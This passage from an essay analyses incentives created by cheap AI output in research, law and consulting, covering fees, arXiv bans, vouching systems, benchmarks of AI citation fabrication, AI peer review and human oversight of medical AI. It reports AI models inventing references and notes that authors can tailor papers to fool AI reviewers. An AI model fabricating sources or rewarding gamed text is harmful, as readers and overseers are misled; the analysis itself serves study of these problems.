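In the earlier example based on that model, a thorough review was worth 6 units to an author, and journals gave one only to ambitious papers. With AI, an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 2 units of effort and a weak one 4.5, which leaves them net gains of 4 and 1.5. If a modest paper would leave either of them a net gain of 1, the weak researcher does best by imitating the strong one and writing an ambitious paper.

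| Fee | Weak researcher: modest / ambitious | Strong researcher: modest / ambitious | What the weak researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1.5 | 1 / 4 | Submits an ambitious paper |
| 1 on every paper | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 3 | Submits an ambitious paper |
| 2 on every paper | −1 / −0.5 | −1 / 2 | Submits nothing |
| 1 on ambitious papers only | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 3 | Submits a modest paper |

A flat fee lowers the value of both kinds of paper by the same amount, so it can't make the weak researcher prefer the modest one. It can only stop her from submitting at all, and then journals also lose the modest paper she could have written well. A fee of between 0.5 and 3 on ambitious papers alone makes her choose the modest paper. The strong researcher submits an ambitious paper in every row.

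A fee can replace the deterrent that effort provided before AI, because AI doesn't reduce the fee. In an example with two kinds of researcher, Achim shows that once papers are easy enough to produce, such fees lead to the same result as if the editor could see each researcher's quality.

The model assumes that an editor can tell how ambitious a paper is without any effort, but this is harder in practice. If journals charged by length or by the number of experiments, authors could split one study into several small papers. According to Gault, such splitting has already become more common on arXiv, even without a fee.

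In practice, submission fees are typically flat. Achim cites a count of 500 economics journals, of which 22.6% charged a submission fee, with a median of $143. A flat fee deters people from submitting papers that have almost no chance of acceptance, but by Achim's reasoning it does little to stop people from passing off weak papers as strong ones.

IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference, designed its 2026 fee to discourage people from submitting many papers. It charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had submitted another paper to the conference.

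That waiver matters because $143 is trivial for a professor with a large grant but may be a serious expense for a doctoral student without one. A fee high enough to make the professor hesitate could exclude the student altogether, however carefully she has checked her work. Waivers for people in poor countries help, but they don't cover unfunded researchers in rich ones.

A refundable deposit would burden careful people less. In the invented example of a $1,000 bounty at curl, each AI-written report was worth $5 to its sender. If senders had to deposit $10 and lost it whenever a report was false, they would lose about $5 per report on average. A researcher who was right half the time would still earn nearly $500 per report. But the volunteers would have to handle payments and argue with people who wanted their $10 back, and some honest newcomers would have no way to pay.

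Rules can also make a failed application reduce a person's future opportunities. The European Research Council planned to make some unsuccessful grant applicants wait up to three years before trying again. Suppose a researcher would have a 5% chance with a rushed proposal this year and a 15% chance with a careful one next year. Without a waiting period, she might as well submit both. If failing this year bars her from applying next year, a rushed proposal gives her a 5% chance now but lowers her chance next year by about 14 percentage points, so she waits.

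More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter against the plan, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). They argued that it would discourage bold ideas and penalise good proposals, early-career researchers and people at poorer institutions. They have a point, because the more good proposals a funder rejects for lack of money, the weaker a rejection is as evidence of carelessness.

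### Bans for unchecked references

arXiv's May 2026 penalty applies to carelessness itself. 404 Media quotes Dietterich as saying that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check AI output, nothing in the paper can be trusted. His examples include made-up references and leftover remarks from the AI, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

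Offenders can't submit to arXiv for a year, and after that they can submit only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted. The Next Web calls this a "one-strike" rule, but the head of the relevant section has to confirm each ban and authors can appeal. Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X rather than on arXiv's site, as Tay notes, so some authors may never have heard of it.

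For most researchers, a year's ban should be worse than the fines that courts impose on lawyers. Suppose a ban is as bad for an author as losing 100 hours of work. Looking up 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes, which is worthwhile if skipping it carries even a 0.7% chance of a ban. Reading the 40 papers for an hour each would be worthwhile only if the chance were at least 40%, and a real paper cited for something it doesn't show would rarely count as incontrovertible evidence. The ban therefore gives authors good reason to confirm that their references exist, but little reason to check whether those references support their claims.

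Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues had estimated that nearly four in five fabricated citations got past arXiv's moderators. According to CERN Courier, arXiv now uses a detection algorithm, and readers can report papers that slip through. Anyone can look up a reference years later, so an author can't be sure that a fabricated one will stay undetected.

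The ban also moves some of the checking from arXiv's moderators to journal referees, because arXiv sends former offenders and people submitting review articles to a journal first. Wang and colleagues warn that safeguards can shift work and errors in this way, and that adopting a policy doesn't show that it deters anyone.

Researchers could test whether the ban works by using Zhao and colleagues' method to see whether fabricated citations on arXiv have fallen since May relative to bioRxiv and SSRN. They could also check for a jump on other sites, since some offenders may just have moved there.

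### Admitting only known people

A project can refuse work from strangers instead of punishing people who submit careless work. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions.

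Submissions still reached record levels in September and October. Fraud may have fallen anyway, because the growth could have come from established authors, whom the rule doesn't affect.

Some open-source projects have become stricter still. In January 2026, tldraw, a company that makes drawing software, began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders. A month later, Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that lets a project accept code only from people a trusted member has vouched for. GitHub has since given every project the option of accepting pull requests only from its own collaborators.

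These rules change the competition because a reputation takes time to earn and a careless contributor can lose it. If new accounts need someone to vouch for them, a banned person can't return just by opening another account, as people did at curl. Whoever vouches for an account also puts their own reputation at risk.

Closing a project to strangers also shuts out careful contributors. A self-taught programmer in a small town may have found a serious bug, but with no contacts in the project she can't get anyone to look at her fix. Open-source projects have traditionally found new maintainers among strangers who sent in a small correction, so a project that turns strangers away may have fewer reviewers in five years.

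curl kept accepting reports from strangers but stopped paying for them. In April 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that worthless AI-written reports had practically disappeared. His team was still very busy, because it was now receiving a growing number of good reports, almost all of which people had prepared with AI.

Ending curl's bounty probably helped, but AI systems also became much better at finding real security flaws during those months, so the reports would have improved even if the payments had continued. Either way, the volunteers did not get their time back, even though a smaller share of the reports were false.

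### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules require people to say when they have used AI. They are easy to introduce and exclude nobody, but people follow them only if admitting AI use hurts them less than the risk of being caught hiding it.

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, and clients pay $150 if she tells them she used AI and nothing if they discover she hid it. She earns more on average by hiding it unless her chance of being caught exceeds 25%, and she can lower that chance by editing out obvious signs of AI. Similar incentives may explain why curl's bug hunters and newspapers so rarely disclosed their AI use. People who take rules seriously are also more likely to disclose, so clients may end up paying less to the freelancers who check their work.

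NIH goes beyond disclosure and refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", though its notice doesn't define "substantially". If it discovers such use after awarding a grant, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. In response, UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that the application is their own original work and that AI did not substantially develop any section of it.

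A signed statement makes it easier to punish people who are caught, but it doesn't help catch them. NIH says it uses software to detect AI text. With penalties this severe, even a good detector could do harm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 honest applications, 100 people would come under suspicion, perhaps because they had used AI to correct their English.

As with court filings, disclosing AI use doesn't show that anyone checked the result. arXiv also requires disclosure, but its ban, like Florida's signature rule, depends on errors that anyone can verify.

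Disclosing AI use helps more when it shows people what to check. If a colleague marks which parts of a report came from AI, the recipient knows where to look first. People have a reason to disclose this honestly as long as doing so brings them help rather than a penalty.

### Agreements to hold back

Limits and penalties usually come from someone with power over all the competitors, such as a funder or a publisher. Where no one has that power, competitors may still be able to agree on a standard.

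If Alder and Birch both promise to check, each could still gain 2 by secretly breaking the promise, so they need an auditor. Suppose the auditor asks to see the notes from randomly chosen reports, and that this gives a one in four chance of catching a firm that skipped its checks. A penalty above 8 would then outweigh the gain on average. If the firms relied instead on the client, who notices errors only one time in 20, the penalty would have to be above 40.

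Some firms prefer to hold back as long as their rivals do. The large firm in Dasdan's example of two unequal firms is one of these, so a binding promise from the small firm is enough to keep both out of the race, even though the large firm has made no such promise.

An agreement also has to cover most of the market. If a third firm, Cedar, doesn't sign and offers two unchecked reports, it takes all the work from Alder and Birch. A single firm's restraint fails for the same reason, because none of its rivals has agreed to hold back. When an agreement covers the whole industry, clients can't switch to a firm outside it.

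In the US and the EU, competitors that agree to limit their output may break competition law, since they could use the same deal to push up prices. Agreeing on a standard for checking is legally less risky than agreeing on a limit on volume. Unions, professional bodies and legislators have more freedom than competing firms to set rules for everyone.

The news company Politico has a union contract that requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduces AI that would materially change journalists' work. If Politico uses AI to gather news, people must oversee it, and it must meet the newsroom's ethical standards. The union complained about live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, which appeared without human review, and about a tool that generated policy reports for subscribers. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had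 broken the contract.

Politico's contract doesn't prohibit AI, but it gives journalists a way to insist on human checks. Journalists can also notice when nobody is checking more easily than readers can, because they see how the newsroom works and not only the finished text. That deals with a weakness of many other rules, which is that violations are hard to detect. But the contract binds only Politico, so if readers want live summaries within seconds, a rival without such a contract can publish them.

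In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the US screenwriters' union, reached an agreement with the major film and television studios that covers most of the industry. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. A studio therefore can't gain an advantage over the others by ordering its writers to use AI. The agreement addresses adoption, the first step in the chain, but contains little about how carefully anyone checks a script. It also doesn't bind video creators outside the studios, who compete for the same viewers.

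### Rewarding fewer and better works

Limits and penalties don't change the prize, so people still have a reason to look for ways around them. Competition for research grants shows how strong that reason can be. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025, so most of the growth came in the final year.

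The ERC's latest Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, attracted 7,710 applications, up 60%. With at most 373 grants available, about 4.8% of applicants will succeed, down from 8.8% in the previous call. AI isn't the only cause of the rise. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) explains that the ERC opened the call to people up to ten years after their PhD, instead of seven, and removed the two-year minimum. But The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, also rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026.

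Written proposals are also becoming harder to tell apart. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The proposals may really have improved, but if nearly all of them score well, small differences between reviewers decide who wins.

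In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, began changing how it assesses grants. It wants faster decisions but says expert human judgment will remain central. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that AI only partly explains the high demand for grants, since tighter university finances also put researchers under more pressure to win them.

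Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon propose shifting from written proposals to judging the past performance of researchers and their teams, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. An AI agent can write a proposal overnight but can't give someone ten years of good research. However, if panels measure performance by counting papers, the pressure to use unchecked AI output moves from proposals to papers, where such output does more lasting damage. Judging past performance would also disadvantage newcomers, who have no record yet.

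Funders can also draw lots among all proposals that pass a basic quality test, as the British Academy has done for some small grants since 2022. Applicants then gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond the threshold, but they can still improve their chances by submitting more proposals, so a lottery needs a strict limit on proposals per person.

Funders and universities can also judge applicants by a few selected works instead of their full publication lists. In 2010, Germany's main research funder, the DFG, limited applicants to five publications in their CVs so that reviewers would read the papers instead of counting them.

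Judging researchers on selected papers reduces the advantage of writing more of them but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a researcher can write three careful papers, each with a 30% chance of being excellent, or six unchecked ones, each with a 10% chance. A committee that counts papers prefers the six. If the committee looks only at each candidate's best paper, the careful researcher has a 66% chance of having an excellent one to submit, compared with 47% for the careless researcher. But if AI lets the careless researcher write 12 papers, that chance rises to 72%, higher than the careful researcher's.

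The committee also needs time to recognise an excellent paper. Reading three papers from each of 100 applicants, at an hour per paper, takes 300 hours. A committee could cut this to 30 hours by reading only the papers of ten shortlisted candidates. But if it chooses those ten by counting publications, researchers still need many publications to get their best work read.

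## Will better AI make checking cheap enough to end the problem?

Limits, fees and bans would matter much less if checking took almost no time or money. People who think the problem is temporary expect AI models to make fewer errors and other AI systems to find most of those that remain. Birch skipped some of its checks because its staff needed five days to trace the sources. If software could do that in ten minutes, Birch would gain almost nothing by skipping the checks. The client could also run the same software on every report before paying, so careless firms would lose business.

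### How often current models invent sources

The best evidence for this view comes from Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 AI models 500 questions based on real court decisions and checked whether the sections of law they cited exist. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. When the models could search the law, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none. Some of the models that anyone can download did far worse, and one invented 53% of the sections it cited from memory.

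Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that used an earlier generation of AI. Those rates also included answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Scientific papers are a harder case than laws, which each country keeps in one official, numbered set. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in only 31.8% of their answers. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated the smallest share, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. Across the whole test, models that named a real paper often gave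 the right first author and invented the rest.

Search helps, but it didn't eliminate made-up references in slightly older models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined web addresses cited by ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025, all with access to search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in a large web archive, so they had probably never existed.

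Newer models have also not always been more accurate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal writing tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of case citations that were invented or had the wrong name fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has released several models since then, so the rise may not have lasted.

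Newer models also cited more cases per document, so the number of invented citations can rise even when the share that are invented falls. A brief with ten citations, 3% of them invented, contains 0.3 invented citations on average. If a newer model cites 40 cases and invents 1%, the average is 0.4. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematics: in each pair of older and newer models, the newer one gave more fabricated references per answer, even where the share of fabricated references did not rise. Those models had no internet access. A plausible explanation is that they had learned to cite sources while searching and kept doing so when they couldn't search.

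Invented sources increasingly come from weaker models and from models that answer from memory. Someone who uses a leading model with search will probably see few of them.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Checking whether a source exists is the easiest check to automate, because it only requires a good list of real sources. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, has a free tool called Citation Lookup that shows the case for a given citation if it exists. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), developers can also use a version that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the nonprofit's database.

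AI models can use such tools on their own work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a web address works. The share of broken addresses in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the share fell below 1% for the other two. A smaller model also used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

A lawyer could already check 20 citations by hand in about 20 minutes, but many of those caught filing false citations hadn't done so. A faster checking tool won't help a lawyer who trusts her clerk's draft and never opens the tool. It would help more if courts ran it automatically on every filing.

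Courts would then have to deal with false alarms. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 real citations that a lookup in the Free Law Project's database couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as invented, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A court that automatically threw out every flagged filing would reject some filings from careful people.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, because someone has to read the source. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI could do this by planting errors in excerpts from legal briefs written before ChatGPT. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors overall, including 83.2% of the false descriptions of what a court had decided but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

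Only about 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Errors are probably much rarer in ordinary briefs than in the test, where half of the excerpts had one, so an even larger share of its warnings would be false in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code agent was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer could use such a tool to find some mistakes cheaply, but would miss many by relying on it alone.

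A correct citation can also lead to the wrong version of a law. In one Thai case, a woman died without a husband, children or living parents, and her sister claimed her old-age payment. The court refused in 2014 because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015, so a model that cited the right section but read the current text concluded that the sister should get the money. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of the 156,650 Thai decisions they examined cite law that has since changed.

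### Is the argument sound?

An argument can fail even if all its sources are real and say what the author claims. In the Thai test, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10 when it had to find the law itself. When the researchers gave it the sections that the court had relied on, its score rose only to 8.04, so most of its remaining errors were in applying the law to the facts.

Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. No database can flag a missing argument, so a lawyer who knows the case has to notice it.

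Mathematics is the main exception. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier steps, so people have to trust only that program, not whoever wrote the proof. It doesn't matter if an AI system found the proof by wild guessing, because Lean rejects any proof with a step that fails, a guarantee that software tests don't offer.

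In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes about *n* to the power of 2.25 steps when each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI formalized the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so mathematicians don't have to check every line of that proof for mistakes like the sign error that made the company withdraw three manuscripts in October.

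People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant. Suppose it said that for any two matrices, there is a fast way to multiply them. This sounds right but is almost worthless, because for any particular pair, the method could be to write out an answer somebody had already worked out. The useful claim is that a single fast method works for every pair. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, so someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. This takes much less time than reading the proof.

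*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) explains why proofs are useful even when they take a long time to check. It divides the time a check takes by how decisive the result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof that takes 100 hours to check and settles the question has an effective checking time of 100 hours. An experiment that takes 20 hours to check but is only a tenth as decisive has an effective checking time of 200 hours. Lean makes checking a proof much faster and leaves the result just as decisive. Most office work can't benefit this way, because nobody can write down in formal language what would make a market report right.

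### An AI review for every paper

Most arguments in research papers are too informal for a proof checker. The AAAI-26 conference tried another approach, adding AI reviews to the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test calculations and searched the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day at a cost of under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

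To test the system, the researchers had an AI model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a model given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Where the planted error was | Found with one instruction | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| How the paper frames its problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
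| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system was best at finding technical errors and worst at finding errors about why the work matters. Weak judgment of novelty and impact was also the most common specific complaint from people who used the reviews. This suggests that deciding whether work was worth doing will be among the last kinds of checking to automate. The percentages of errors found may be too high, though, because real errors can be subtler than planted ones and an AI model judged whether each review had found the error. They also don't show how many false criticisms the reviews contained.

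In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, especially for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused too much on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have had trouble finding, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

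AI and human reviewers therefore seem to find different problems, which is a good reason to use both. But the conference didn't replace any human reviewers with AI, so the pilot doesn't show that AI can reduce their workload. Some respondents complained that the long AI reviews gave them more to read.

Authors can also tailor their papers to an AI reviewer and get higher scores without better evidence. Wang and colleagues warn that AI reviewers can therefore look more reliable in tests on a fixed set of papers than they will be once authors can try out drafts on them. The AAAI-26 system gave no scores, so authors had less to aim for. Lean doesn't have this weakness, because better wording can't make an invalid proof step pass its check.

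### When the AI knows more than the person checking it

In some kinds of medical diagnosis, the person checking an AI's answer may no longer be able to recognise a right one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a leading medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

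Hospitals would normally give the hardest cases to specialists or teams (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between AI and actual care. The simulation also did not show whether patients would be better off (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to study the system with real patients.

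If the gap on hard cases is real, a generalist who diagnoses each patient again and overrules the AI whenever they disagree would make the results worse. Every patient would end up with her diagnosis, so accuracy would fall from the AI's 83% to her own 36%.

She would do better to overrule the AI only when she sees a clear mistake. Of every 100 hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. If she notices half of those mistakes and makes the right diagnosis 36% of the time, she corrects about three. But she will also reject some correct diagnoses and replace most of them with wrong ones. If she rejects more than about 6% of the AI's correct diagnoses, patients are better off without her check.

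People can still do useful checks without being better at diagnosis than the AI. A nurse can confirm that a blood test belongs to the right patient and that the AI's input includes the drugs he takes. Before a dangerous operation, a doctor can order another test whose result doesn't depend on her judgment or the AI's.

Hospitals can also audit outcomes by picking patients at random and comparing the AI's diagnoses with what doctors eventually found. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is very likely below 1%. That holds about equally well whether the AI made 10,000 diagnoses or a million, so hospitals don't have to audit more cases as the AI makes more diagnoses, as they would if they checked every one.

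Auditing a sample of diagnoses measures how often the AI is wrong, but it doesn't protect patients outside the sample. An error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong diagnoses in a million. Sampling is better suited to work where a single error does little harm or someone can correct it later. It also requires someone to eventually find out the right answer. A hospital may learn from a biopsy that the AI was wrong, but an employer who uses AI to screen applicants will rarely learn how good the rejected ones would have been.

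### Why cheaper checks may not end the race

People can use the time they save on checking to produce more. You and colleagues model this for peer review. They assume that reviewers can verify a share *q* of all claims:

*q* = *B* / (*R* × *C*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *B* is the reviewing capacity, *R* the number of claims and *C* the effective time needed to verify each one. In the earlier example, a field has 6,000 hours of reviewing time for 1,000 papers. If each paper counts as one claim and takes six hours to verify, reviewers can verify all of them. If AI halves the time per paper to three hours but authors submit three times as many papers, verifying all 3,000 would take 9,000 hours, so reviewers could verify only two thirds of them. With 6,000 papers, they could verify only a third.

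Authors have less reason to be careful when reviewers verify a smaller share of papers. Suppose an hour of careful research is worth at most 3 to an author. An hour spent making the paper look impressive is worth 6 if nobody verifies the paper, and nothing if somebody does. When reviewers verify two thirds of papers, an hour of polishing is worth 2 on average, so careful research can still be the better choice. When they verify one third, polishing is worth 4, and the author does best to spend all her time on it. You and colleagues point out that a journal may still have an excellent reputation at that point, because it earned that reputation when reviewers could keep up.

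In their model, AI doesn't have to make things worse. The outcome depends on whether the number of claims grows faster than reviewers' ability to check them. They want developers to build AI that tests the evidence, for example by checking whether a paper's code matches its claims, instead of imitating reviewers' scores. This would increase *B* or reduce *C*.

A firm's temptation to skip checks depends on how long checking takes compared with drafting. Alder needed one day to draft a report with AI and four to check it, so it could produce five times as many reports by not checking. If better AI makes drafting and checking both ten times faster, Alder can still produce five times as many by skipping the checks. But if drafting still takes a day and checking falls to a tenth of a day, skipping increases output by only 10%, and few clients would accept a riskier report for so small a gain.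 Faster checking can therefore remove the pressure to skip checks, but only if checking speeds up much more than drafting does. That may already have happened for citations, but not for judging whether an argument is sound or a project is worthwhile.

Better AI also makes errors rarer and so easier to miss. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 reports contain an error and a reader catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. The AI then improves until only ten in 1,000 reports contain an error. After reading hundreds of correct reports, the reader pays less attention and catches only five. The improvement still helps, because five errors get through instead of 20. But if the firm responds by producing more than four times as many reports, more errors reach its clients than at the start.

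A reader also has less reason to check a report when errors are rare. Firms could counter this by planting a few errors in the reports they give to readers to check, as Biswas and colleagues did to test their AI reviewer. The firms would then remove any planted errors the readers missed before delivering the reports. If a reader misses most of them, she has probably stopped checking or doesn't know what to look for. A manager could find out which and give her more time or better training.
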